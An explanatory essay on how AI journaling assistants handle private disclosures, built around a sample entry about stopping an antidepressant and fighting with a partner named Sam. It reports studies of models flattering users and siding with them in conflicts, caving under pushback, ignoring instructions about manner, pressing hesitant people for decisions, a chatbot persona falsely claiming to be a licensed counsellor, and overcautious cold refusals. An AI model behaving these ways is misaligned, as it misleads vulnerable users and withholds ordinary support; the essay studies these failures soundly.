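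The peer counsellors could spot a bad reply and steer the model back, a finding that will probably hold for newer models too. One of them said, "I am knowledgeable enough to redirect it". Most people writing in a journal don't have that training. This is the reason for a competence rule, and it applies however good the average reply becomes.

*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on scenarios designed around professional duties in China. The table below gives the rates for four groups of duties. The third column counts only conversations in which the first reply was acceptable.

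| Duty the scenario tested | Violation in first reply | Violation later, after a good start | Violation at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, service arrangements and crisis management | 51% | 73% | 87% |
| Competence, scope and referral | 15% | 55% | 62% |
| Boundaries and multiple relationships | 23% | 46% | 59% |
| Confidentiality, privacy and records | 12% | 44% | 51% |

The scenarios deliberately target these duties, so the figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, and they provide little direct evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. The difference between the first reply and later ones is more informative. On confidentiality, the models began well in about seven out of eight conversations, then went wrong in almost half of those. A developer who checked only an assistant's first reply to the sample entry, and not its replies ten messages later, would miss most of the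 failures.

Iftikhar and colleagues suggest certification, regular audits and penalties for products that companies market for mental health. The APA's advisory recommends independent audits before release, followed by continuing human review of a representative sample of conversations. Human review conflicts with confidentiality, because someone has to read private entries to check whether the assistant handles them properly. Therapy offers a partial answer, since trainees discuss their clients with a supervisor, but the clients know this from the start and know the supervisor's name. An AI journal could similarly ask users to volunteer their entries for review, though the volunteers might not be representative.

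### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies have written their own guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles, rules and worked examples, with an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining its values and leaves more to the model's judgment. The table compares their guidance on the points that matter most for private disclosures. OpenAI has since revised its document, most recently in August 2026, when it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

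| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Avoid language that could add to isolation or reliance on the assistant | Give support, and help the person find other sources of it; accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection |
| Privacy | Don't reveal or help gather private information about people | Weigh privacy against other values; never help a business collect its users' data illegally |
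| Honesty | Don't mislead the user; some polite phrases are acceptable | Don't tell even white lies |
| Paternalism | Maximise users' autonomy where that is safe | Avoid moralising; stop suggesting professional help if the user asks and there is no sign of risk |

OpenAI added its guidance on reliance in October 2025, under the heading "Respect real-world ties". This is a root-level rule, so neither a user nor a business that builds a journal on the model can switch it off. In its text, Anthropic is more accepting of reliance itself. But under either company's guidance, the assistant would probably respond to the sample entry kindly, without lecturing the writer about the medication or presenting itself as a substitute for Sam.

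The two companies differ more on pleasantries. OpenAI allows phrases such as "I'm happy to help" as ordinary politeness. Anthropic's rule against white lies is stricter and closer to the practitioners' complaint about "I understand".

Neither document has anything as detailed as a record-keeping guideline. Both cover what a model should write much more than what the company should store, so a therapist's duties would add the most guidance on storage.

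The companies can also revise their rules whenever they like. OpenAI lists four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, while the APA has amended its 2002 code twice. Quick revision is useful when products change every few months. But the company that writes the rules also decides whether it has broken them, and a user who thinks ChatGPT fostered reliance has no ethics committee to complain to.

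### Would clinical rules make the assistant cold?

People disagree about how many of a therapist's duties an assistant should take on. One side argues that a listener's duties come from their position, whatever their job title. On this view, someone who invites secrets gains power over the person who tells them, and a company invites secrets when it builds a warm, attentive assistant with a long memory, even if it adds a disclaimer. Iftikhar and colleagues cite a Character.AI persona called "Therapist" that claimed to be a licensed counsellor, had a small note at the bottom of the page telling users to treat everything as fiction, and had taken part in over 40 million conversations. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the argument beyond mental health and calls for testing legal, financial and educational advice against professional standards too.

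Those who oppose holding assistants to a therapist's duties point out that most confidences never reach a professional. People confide in friends, hairdressers and strangers on trains, and would be put off if asked to sign a consent form. An assistant that treats every sad sentence as a clinical matter will hedge, refer the user elsewhere and withdraw. It may do this most to the people with the fewest alternatives, and the APA itself acknowledges that these tools may be the only private outlet some young people have. Some users already complain about this. In *The Same Weights*, the blogger cindieknzz describes a "cold-doorway thing" and suspects a safety filter that reacts to signs of attachment. That explanation is one person's guess, but the experience is easy to believe.

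The second side is right to worry about a cold tone, but clinical ethics doesn't require one. The reply at 3:30 in the morning was cautious enough to satisfy a lawyer, and a psychologist condemned it. Therapists have to know their limits and stay engaged with the person while explaining them, so a developer who responds to professional standards by adding refusals has misread them.

Most of the duties in this section also don't affect what the assistant says in its replies. Keeping the journal store separate, giving notice before a model is withdrawn and getting permission before training on entries would all burden the company, but they wouldn't make the assistant any colder to the writer. The comparison with a friend is also weakest here, because a friend forgets most of what we say and doesn't keep a searchable transcript of it alongside those of millions of other people. To confide safely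 in an assistant about a fight, a person needs to ask how the conversation will be stored, which they wouldn't have to ask a friend.

Warm language remains a real point of conflict, because the practitioners' objection to simulated empathy, taken strictly, would rule out much of what makes a reply feel kind. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, predicts that people will form real emotional connections with ChatGPT, and removing a few phrases is unlikely to prevent that. A workable compromise is for the assistant to describe the writer's situation without making claims about itself. For example, it could say "That sounds like a lonely week", which is kind and probably true, instead of "I know how you feel", which is unnecessary and dishonest.

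## Should the assistant nudge the writer or stay neutral?

A sympathetic reply can steer a writer even if it contains no advice. "That sounds like a lonely week" is a kind reply to the sample entry, but the entry describes only events, not feelings. The writer may have been lonely, angry, or relieved to have a room alone, and now has to accept or correct the assistant's interpretation.

A nudge pushes the writer towards a particular action without removing other choices. A non-directive response helps the writer explore a matter without steering them towards a conclusion. Most replies fall somewhere between the two. The table lists possible replies to the sample entry, from the least pressure to the most.

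| Kind of reply | Example | What the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting back | "You've been off the antidepressant for a week without telling Sam, and you two fought again." | Emphasis |
| Open question | "What has this week been like?" | A topic |
| Reframing | "Maybe not telling Sam was a way to keep one decision for yourself." | A meaning the writer didn't give |
| Suggestion | "You could ask a pharmacist about stopping the tablets." | An action to consider |
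| Pressing for a decision | "Are you going to tell Sam tonight or tomorrow?" | A demand, with a short list of acceptable answers |

The order is rough because wording matters as much as type. "Why haven't you told Sam?" is an open question, but it implies the writer owes someone an explanation. The suggestion about the pharmacist is easier to ignore than that question.

### Two approaches from counselling

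Counsellors have argued about this since the 1940s, when the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed non-directive therapy. *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1946) describes a counsellor who offers warmth, lets clients express or withhold whatever they like, and shows understanding by reflecting and clarifying their attitudes. The counsellor accepts those attitudes without approving or disapproving of them, and avoids questions, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. Only the first of the five replies in the table would meet this standard.

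Rogers based these rules on his belief that clients have a strong drive towards maturity, know which subjects they are ready to explore, and will stop before a subject becomes too painful. He also thought the insights they reach themselves are more accurate than any a therapist could give them. Rogers was presenting his own method and was very confident in it, promising good results in "the great majority of cases".

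The method is harder than it looks. Rogers quotes a young minister who kept making small mistakes while learning it, such as reflecting the content of a client's remark instead of the feeling. The sample entry makes this mistake hard to avoid, because the assistant would have to guess the feeling. Reflecting only the content would just repeat the entry back to the writer. Rogers's clients also came back, for three interviews in one of his examples and thirty in another, so a counsellor who held back in one interview could see what the client raised in the next. An assistant may get to send only one message before the writer closes the app.

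Motivational interviewing keeps much of Rogers's manner but adds a goal. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* (Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the psychologist William Miller, who published the first paper on it in the mid-1980s. Counsellors first used it with people who had alcohol problems, partly as an alternative to confronting them. The counsellor assumes that the client has mixed feelings about changing, and uses open questions and reflective listening to draw out the client's own reasons to change. They discuss why the client might change before they discuss how.

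Motivational interviewing suits decisions like whether to tell Sam. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which describes using the method by text chat, gives telling loved ones about a problem as an example of a choice people feel torn about. The helpline's counsellors begin without pressure, and only later draw out reasons and help with a plan.

Resnicow and colleagues distinguish "directional" conversations from "directive" ones. A conversation about smoking is directional because the counsellor hopes the client will smoke less. It becomes directive if the counsellor takes over the decision or uses controlling language. Motivational interviewing is usually directional and rarely directive, although a counsellor may give clear advice to a client who asks for it.

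They also propose a rule for when genetic counsellors should try to influence a person's choice. If a test would clearly improve someone's treatment or monitoring, as with some hereditary cancers, the counsellor may try to persuade them to take it. If the benefit depends on the person's values, as with a test for Huntington's disease, the counsellor should stay neutral. The counsellor should usually stay neutral in cases in between as well. An assistant could use this rule too, because it lets the approach vary with what is at stake in each choice.

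In motivational interviewing, the counsellor encourages the client's arguments for change and avoids reinforcing the arguments against it. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review of trials, suggests that exploring mixed feelings at length may have made some people less motivated to have the test. So an assistant that asks for the pros and cons of telling Sam could also influence the decision.

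Nudging also raises a problem of consent. Someone who sees a counsellor about smoking usually knows what the conversation is for, but the writer of the sample entry hasn't agreed to any goal. *Motivational Interviewing*, an overview of the method, lists taking medication as prescribed as an example of a clearly positive outcome. That is reasonable for many drugs, but a person can have good reasons to come off an antidepressant, such as side effects or sustained recovery. An assistant that quietly steered the writer back to the tablets would be pursuing a goal that neither the writer nor a doctor had set.

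### An audit of one agent's conversations

A developer might hope to settle the matter by instructing the model to be supportive but not too agreeable. Serena Soh's team gave similar instructions to the GPT-4o agent in their trial of career reflection. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues published an audit of how the agent behaved under those instructions.

They analysed all 17,930 turns from the trial's two runs, where a turn is one message from either side. The turns came from 185 participants in 687 sessions. For each agent turn, the researchers recorded which of nine "moves" it contained:

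- an open question
- a closed question
- restating or interpreting what the participant said
- validation, which covers praise, approval and reassurance
- a challenge, meaning a doubt or counterpoint the participant hadn't raised
- advice
- managing the task
- asking the participant to settle on something
- asking several questions at once

The average agent turn contained 2.8 of these. The researchers gave each participant turn one category, such as exploring, committing or describing a barrier. They also noted whether the turn contained an insight, and rated how firmly the participant worded any position on a scale from 1 to 5.

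Two people independently coded 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. The team then tested four language models on the turns where both people agreed. For each code, the team used a model that agreed with the two people at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Between them, two of the models did all the labelling. The two people agreed well on most codes but poorly on challenge, with a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa tends to be low for rare events. The exact rate of challenges is uncertain because of this poor agreement, but they were clearly rare.

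The next table shows how the agent behaved in the second run, with the national sample.

| Instruction to the agent | What it did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of turns |
| Finish with the scripted ending | Complied in 98% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable or validate everything | Validated in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |
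| Summarise occasionally | Restated or interpreted in 84% of turns |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that anyone could check from its output, and ignored rules about manner. Their best evidence is that the agent challenged people in 1.1% of turns in the first run, when the team hadn't asked for any challenge, and at almost exactly the same rate when the team did ask.

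The agent also broke rules that were easy to check. In the first run, the team told it to ask one question at a time, but it asked several at once in 39% of its turns. It was also supposed to collect at least 15 responses per session, but did so in only 7% of sessions. Firmer wording may have reduced praise, since validation fell from 84% of turns in the first run to 52% in the second, although the participants had also changed. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But a developer who tells a model to stay neutral would still have to read transcripts to check that it does.

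The agent praised participants after about half of their turns, whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and after 67% of the turns in which they committed to something. In the hand-coded sample, about 40% of the validation was trivial, consisting of brief openers like "Great". But after a participant took a position, the agent affirmed it 42 times as often as it challenged it. An assistant with this habit might respond to the sample entry by congratulating the writer on taking control of their health, which would be a bad thing to say to someone who may have stopped a drug abruptly.

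Even so, praise had no link to how participants fared. Those who received more praise reported more doubt about their careers, but they had also started with more doubt, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. The agent validated one person in 24% of its turns and another in 73%, so a large effect would probably have been visible. But everyone received some praise, so the audit can't show what would happen without any. The coders also couldn't judge whether the agent was endorsing a bad career choice. Sycophancy, or agreement at the expense of good advice, is a separate risk, and probably a greater one when someone describes a fight with a partner.

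### Asking again when someone hasn't decided

Asking people to decide was the only behaviour associated with a worse outcome, and the agent's script required it. In the second run, the agent did this about ten times per person.

Unlike the online form, the agent almost always asked again when someone hesitated. In one exchange that the researchers paraphrase, a participant had to choose between asking people for advice and applying widely for jobs, but wanted to do both. The agent praised the combination, then asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant guessed asking for advice, maybe next week.

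Participants responded to 1,145 of these demands, and 15.3% of the responses weren't decisions. After the agent asked again, 55% of those exchanges ended in a commitment, but these commitments were weakly worded, averaging 3.82 on the five-point certainty scale compared with about 4.3 for other decisions. One exchange in nine ended with the participant describing obstacles or frustration.

Nepal and colleagues then compared the number of demands with career doubt at the end of the programme for the 107 people with complete data. Among people of the same age, gender and initial doubt, those who received one standard deviation more demands ended up, on average, 0.25 standard deviations more doubtful (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). The link remained when the researchers allowed for how much people wrote and how long they spent. Of 32 such tests, this was the only one that remained statistically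 significant after correction for the number of tests.

This link is observational, since the study did not randomly assign participants to face more or less pressure. Undecided people attract more demands because they keep failing to choose, and they may end up more doubtful for the same reason. A questionnaire at the start can't fully measure how undecided someone is. The coefficient fell to 0.13 when the researchers left out the planning day, which had the most demands. In the smaller student run it was 0.10, which could easily be chance. None of the agent's behaviours predicted any outcome a month later.

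The evidence against asking twice is even weaker. The number of repeated demands, counted separately, was not reliably linked to doubt, so the case against them rests on the half-hearted commitments that followed. Participants also usually sounded surer of themselves at the end of a session than at the beginning, so the conversations seemed to go well at the time.

Nepal and colleagues recommend asking for a decision only once and treating "I'm not sure" as an answer. They also advise against praising an option in the same message that asks someone to choose, which the agent did in 45% of its requests. These rules are easy to follow, so they are worth following even if the link with doubt isn't causal. They matter more for a private entry than for a career plan, because the assistant has less reason to ask for a decision. If the writer doesn't know whether to tell Sam, the assistant can accept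 that without asking them to decide.

### Whether prompting for a plan changes anything

A supporter of nudges could reply that reflection is of little use if nothing changes afterwards. Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026) tested this in *Not All Nudges Land* with 369 entries from the first six weeks of MindScape, the Dartmouth study in which GPT-4 wrote journal prompts from students' phone data.

They used a language model to sort the prompts into two types. "Redirective" prompts invited a goal or plan, for example by asking the student to think of someone to reconnect with. "Reflective" prompts were open-ended. The model also labelled whether each entry stated an intention to change something. Students stated one in 49.5% of responses to redirective prompts, compared with 9.3% for reflective ones. This large difference is unsurprising, since the redirective prompts asked for intentions.

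The researchers then used the phone data to compare the relevant behaviour in the three days before and after each entry. Behaviour improved after 27 of the 71 entries that stated an intention, a rate not reliably different from that of other entries. So the prompts led writers to state plans, but there was no general sign that the plans led to action.

Behaviour that depended on other people rarely changed. Time at fraternity and sorority houses rose after 15% of the relevant entries, conversations at places to eat after 22%, and measures of phone calls after 25% to 31%. Rates of improvement varied much more for activities students could do alone. Walking improved in 58% of cases, but gym time in only 20% and cycling in 12.5%.

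These figures call for a lot of caution because the study had only 20 students and didn't compare prompted days with similar days without a prompt. The method counted "no change" as a failure, so anything a student rarely did would tend to score badly whatever the prompt. The most improved behaviour, at 63%, was receiving text messages, which the researchers class as driven by individual decisions even though someone else has to send them.

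The labels are also unreliable. When the researchers checked 30 entries by hand, they agreed with the model only about 70% of the time. One of their own examples of a reflective prompt is a request for a plan, since it suggests a new evening routine and asks, "What change could you make tonight?"

The result is still a reason to expect little from a prompt such as "What could you do this week to reconnect with Sam?" The writer could probably think of a plan, but it would depend on Sam's cooperation. If it didn't work, the writer could have another failure to record.

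Mehjabin and colleagues suggest following up the next day when someone states a short, vague intention. This would be sensible for a plan to walk more, but for "I should probably tell Sam", it would mean asking again after a hesitant answer, which the audit advises against. The two recommendations are compatible if the assistant follows up only when the writer has asked for reminders.

### Can any reply be neutral?

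An assistant that tries to stay neutral still gives some part of the entry more attention than the rest every time it replies. Asking "What has this week been like?" makes the week the topic. If the entry mentions both Sam and a medication, asking "How are things with Sam?" moves the medication into the background, and asking about the medication does the same to Sam. Even a reply that repeats the entry has to put something last, and people tend to respond to whatever came last.

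A model influences the writer more when it supplies feelings. In *DiaryMate* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024), 24 science and technology students in South Korea kept an online diary for ten days. On request, a language model offered up to five sentences to add, either continuing the entry or building on keywords. The students wrote 215 entries, asked for suggestions 932 times and accepted a sentence 434 times.

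Some of the diary writers adopted the feelings expressed in the model's suggestions as well as the wording. One said that after reading the suggestions, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said." Another looked back at the finished diary and thought it read like someone else's story. A third put the model's sentences in quotation marks to keep them separate from her own.

Other students found the suggestions useful because they could disagree with them. They compared the five versions with their own reaction and sometimes recognised a thought they hadn't put into words. Students who asked for more continuations also tended to write longer entries, although the number of sentences they accepted made no difference. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, and the study had no group without the model, so it can't show how often people's accounts of their feelings changed. Some students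 noticed this happening to them, and it may have happened to others who didn't notice.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could ask questions instead of writing sentences. This would help, but a question can also suggest a feeling. "What made you so angry with Sam?" suggests anger to the writer just as a finished sentence would. A better question leaves room for an answer the assistant didn't expect. "Is there a part of this you want to talk about?" still assumes that the writer may want to talk, but it lets the writer say whether the problem is Sam, the tablets or the spare room.

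In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller standard, with five principles for AI reflection tools that aim to keep people the main interpreters of their own experience. The principles draw on Aristotle's ethics and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. The last column below applies each one to the sample entry.

| Principle | What it requires | For the sample entry |
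|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | Reflection and meaning start with the writer | Don't explain why the writer stopped the tablets |
| Calibrated responsiveness | Support fits the writer's state and recedes when they want space | Keep a late-night reply short |
| Reflective ambiguity | Several interpretations stay open | Don't sum up the fight as a failing relationship |
| Transparency of mediation | The writer can see how the tool reached its output | Make clear which words prompted a remark about withdrawal |
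| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | The tool supports growth over time, in line with the writer's values | Let the writer compare this entry with later ones |

They compared these principles with six apps: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper. Mindsera automatically summarised a person's state in figures such as "25% stress and 75% frustration", which leaves little ambiguity. Wysa by default sent people with ongoing stress to a gratitude list. Day One mostly left people to write, which protects their independence but gives little help to someone who doesn't know how to begin.

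They also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to start their reflection always or mostly by themselves, and 13 thought that an entry rephrased by an AI would not reflect their own thoughts. But for help with a difficulty in their lives, 11 chose objective advice and strategies, while five chose soothing words. A survey this small can't show much about users in general, and stated preferences may not match what helps people. Even so, the answers are a reminder that someone can want practical information but resent being told what they feel.

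The framework hasn't been tested against outcomes, and its principles can conflict. Internal origination favours waiting for the writer to raise a subject, while calibrated responsiveness can require the assistant to offer unrequested help. In the case of the stopped medication, the assistant has to choose between them.

### What to say about the medication

A writer who blames Sam for what are really withdrawal symptoms might make a decision about the relationship based on that mistake. If the assistant says nothing about the antidepressant, the writer is free to choose but has less of the information they need to choose well.

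Therapists who don't prescribe drugs face the same problem. *Guidance for Psychological Therapists* (Guy, Davies and Rizq, 2019) was written to help them talk with clients who are taking psychiatric drugs or coming off them. According to the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, its purposes include supporting clients' own decisions about these drugs and preventing therapists from mistaking withdrawal for a return of the original problem. A therapist can therefore inform a client about withdrawal without taking over the decision.

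The genetic counsellors' rule helps to separate the questions in the entry. Whether to take an antidepressant at all and whether to tell Sam both depend partly on the writer's values and experience, so the assistant should stay neutral on them. It should nudge the writer only on how to stop safely, because that is mainly a medical question and getting advice on it from a pharmacist or the prescriber has a clear benefit and little downside.

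The assistant also shouldn't assume that the writer did something reckless. The writer says only that Sam doesn't know. A doctor may have agreed to the change and supervised a gradual reduction. A suitable reply might be:

> "That's a lot for one week. Stopping an antidepressant all at once can cause irritability, dizziness and bad sleep, so if that's how you stopped, some of how you feel may be withdrawal. If you haven't already, it's worth asking a pharmacist or your prescriber this week how to come off it safely or whether to restart. We can talk about that, or about anything else you wrote."

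In this reply, the assistant nudges the writer by recommending a particular action and a rough time for it. It doesn't tell the writer to restart the drug, because it doesn't know which drug it is or the dose. It also doesn't say whether Sam ought to know, or praise or criticise the decision to stop taking the drug. The last sentence lets the writer choose the subject or end the conversation.

A counsellor trained in motivational interviewing might first ask what the writer already knows about stopping suddenly, then fill in the gaps and ask what they think of it. This is more respectful when the conversation is sure to continue. In a journal, the writer may read one reply and go to bed, so that reply should include the important information.

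Some writers will find even this intrusive. They opened a journal to vent and received advice about tablets, so next time they may not mention the tablets. That is a good reason to keep the advice to two sentences and not to repeat it if the writer moves on to the fight with Sam. The assistant would need something new before raising it again, such as a mention of dizziness or a question about poor sleep.

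## How should the assistant respond to one side of a relationship conflict?

The writer can correct the assistant if it misreads them, but Sam, the writer's partner, isn't in the conversation and may not know it is happening. The writer has told the assistant only that the couple fought, that it wasn't the first time, and that the writer slept in the spare room. The assistant has no information about what the fight was about or whose idea the spare room was. Sam could have written an equally sincere entry that night about a partner who has been irritable all week and won't explain why.

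More detail from the writer wouldn't solve this. Ten further paragraphs would still contain only what one upset person noticed and remembered.

### How therapists handle an absent partner

Couple therapists mostly avoid the problem of one-sided accounts by hearing both people. They usually treat the relationship as the client and try not to rule on who is right, partly because someone who feels outnumbered tends to stop coming.

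An individual therapist may hear about a partner for months without meeting them. The APA code, with some exceptions, allows psychologists to give an opinion on a person's psychological characteristics only after examining that person adequately. So a therapist who has never met Sam shouldn't tell a client that Sam is a narcissist, and an assistant with 21 words to go on has even less basis for saying so.

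The therapist can still respond to the client's pain. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, made validation one of its main techniques. The therapist shows the client how a feeling makes sense given their situation, without necessarily agreeing with what the client concludes from it. A therapist can confidently say "It makes sense that you felt shut out" without knowing whether Sam actually shut the client out.

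Family therapists also ask how the absent person would describe events. A question like "What would Sam say about last night?" can help a client reconsider a fixed view of what happened, but it sounds like a defence of Sam if the therapist asks it first. The clinicians quoted in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) disagreed about how much a chatbot should agree with a client. One thought agreement helped when the person needed validation, another objected that it "doesn't challenge thinking", and a third wanted the chatbot to challenge the client later in the conversation.

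### What happens to people when an AI agrees with them

The main evidence that taking the user's side does harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. Across general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people who answered the same questions. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

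The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and saw an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with an AI for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the AI to either endorse or disapprove of the person's actions.

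People whose AI agreed with them were more convinced that they had been right. Their ratings were 62% and 43% higher than the other group's in the imagined conflicts, and 25% higher in the real ones, a gap of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. A friendlier or more mechanical tone made no clear difference to either result.

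Participants rated the agreeable replies higher and often described the AI that gave them as "objective" or "fair". These replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

These experiments compared an agreeable AI with a critical one and had no neutral version, so they can't show whether the agreeable AI made people more stubborn or the critical one made them humbler. Cheng and colleagues note that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. So if an assistant only repeats the sample entry back, the writer may take that as support against Sam.

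Later work makes the harm look less certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic AI with one that offered several perspectives. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not led people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study measured different outcomes from Cheng's, so it isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that some of the gap Cheng found came from comparing the sycophantic AI with a disapproving one.

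Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared talking to an AI with not talking to one. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as choosing investments or sharing money with a stranger. The AI favoured arguments for what people were already inclined to do, but talking to it moved their choices away from that inclination by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The researchers think the AI supplied enough useful information to outweigh the flattery.

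That explanation probably doesn't apply to Sam. In an investment task, the AI can see the whole problem and point out something the person overlooked. In a quarrel, the person has often overlooked something that only their partner knows, so the assistant can't point it out.

A disclaimer is unlikely to make up for a partisan reply. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with an AI that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the AI slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were just as convinced they were right and no more willing to make amends. A sentence in the reply itself might work better than a banner, but an assistant still shouldn't condemn Sam and then add that it has heard only one side.

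### Do current models still take sides?

Researchers call it social sycophancy when a model protects the user's self-image even though criticism is warranted. The most widely used test of it is *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). One part gives a model the same conflict twice, told once by each side.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this part on four newer models in May 2026, with 1,000 pairs of stories. They used each company's consumer website and its API, which lets developers build a model into their own apps. The model had to state whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The table gives the share of conflicts in which it cleared both people.

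| Model | Cleared both sides on the website | Cleared both sides through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Three of the four models were more likely to agree with whoever was talking when used as consumer chatbots than through the API. An AI journal that runs on one of these models through the API may therefore treat Sam differently than the chatbot would. The companies update these products often, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default while the researchers were still collecting data.

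Models also withhold criticism of a user that they would make of a stranger. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts about conflicts, once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as a message from the user. When a model judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often dropped the criticism when the post came from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this least, in 28% of cases, and a Llama model did it most, in 46%. For most models, the rate rose further when they were given information that the user had recently felt bad, particularly lonely or distressed, which a memory feature might supply.

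A writer who wants a franker opinion could use this result by presenting the quarrel as someone else's, but the assistant would still have only one side's account.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 real chats in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of the chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. One example it gives is agreeing, based on one person's account, that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Users pushed back more often in relationship chats than in others, and across all topics Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back.

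The company then trained Claude on invented relationship scenarios that included this kind of pressure. In a test built from conversations that had previously gone wrong, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company evaluated its own model and acknowledges that other changes to the model may explain some of the improvement.

The assistant's first reply may also be better than the one it gives when questioned. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then asked, "Are you sure?" Both models were more likely to accept the user's version of events in their second replies. The size of this change is uncertain because the human and automated scores differed widely on some measures.

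### When balance is the mistake

A developer could respond by making the assistant challenge people more, and that would raise its score on some of the tests. In the two-sided test, a model fails only if it tells both people they were not at fault. A model that blamed the user every time would get a perfect score, although its verdicts would be just as inconsistent.

*ELEPHANT* also counts a reply as more sycophantic if it acknowledges the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test, aims to avoid penalising empathy. Its developers had a model write deliberately cold replies, which passed *ELEPHANT*'s checks but mostly failed a check for validation that fits the situation. Someone who writes about a painful night and is cross-examined will probably write less next time. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs, and 55% most wanted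 to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them, not because they thought its advice was more objective.

A balanced response does the most harm when the writer describes abuse. Suppose the entry had continued, "Sam took my keys so I couldn't leave." Asking how the evening looked to Sam would treat coercion as a difference of opinion. Many people in this position already wonder whether they are overreacting, and their partner may be telling them so. Careful couple therapists see each partner alone before joint sessions and ask about violence and fear, since a person may not be able to answer honestly in front of their partner.

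Models differ widely in what they classify as abuse. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, gave four models 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum and asked whether each described partner violence. OpenAI's model and Grok 3 flagged 12% to 20% of the posts, while Gemini 3 and Llama 4 flagged 30% to 40%. No experts had labelled the posts, so the study can't show which models were right. It also didn't test how the models would reply to the posts, and a model that labels a post correctly may still respond badly.

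The researchers then changed only the genders in each story. In stories about a man and a woman, OpenAI's model reported violence in 16% of cases when the woman was the victim and 12% when the man was. Grok's rates were 20% and 16%, and the other two models' rates barely changed. The sample entry gives no gender for Sam or the writer, so an assistant that guessed their genders could take the same words more or less seriously depending on its guess.

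If a user writes that their partner Sam took their keys so they couldn't leave, the assistant can respond without first establishing what happened. It can describe the behaviour without diagnosing Sam: "Taking your keys so you can't leave is controlling, and it isn't something you caused." It can then ask whether the user feels safe and mention a domestic abuse helpline. If the account is incomplete, this reply does Sam little harm, whereas a balanced reply to a true account could persuade the user not to seek help.

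Taking the writer's side can also go too far here. Telling the writer to leave tonight could be dangerous, because violence often gets worse when someone tries to leave. Advising them to change a password can also be risky, because the change may alert a partner who has been monitoring the account. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts evaluated chatbots' answers to real survivors' questions for accuracy, completeness, safety and actionability, and an answer could fail on all four even if it agreed with everything the survivor wrote.

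### Two replies about Sam

Nothing in the sample entry describes abuse, but "fought" doesn't rule it out, and the writer could be keeping the secret out of fear, shame or a wish not to worry Sam. The assistant needs a reply that suits all of these possibilities. Each of the first two columns in the table forms a complete reply when read from top to bottom.

| Siding against Sam | Leaving Sam's view open | The difference |
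|---|---|---|
| "You shouldn't have to sleep in the spare room because of Sam." | "Another fight and then a night in the spare room sounds painful." | The open reply responds to the hurt without saying who caused it. The writer may have chosen the spare room. |
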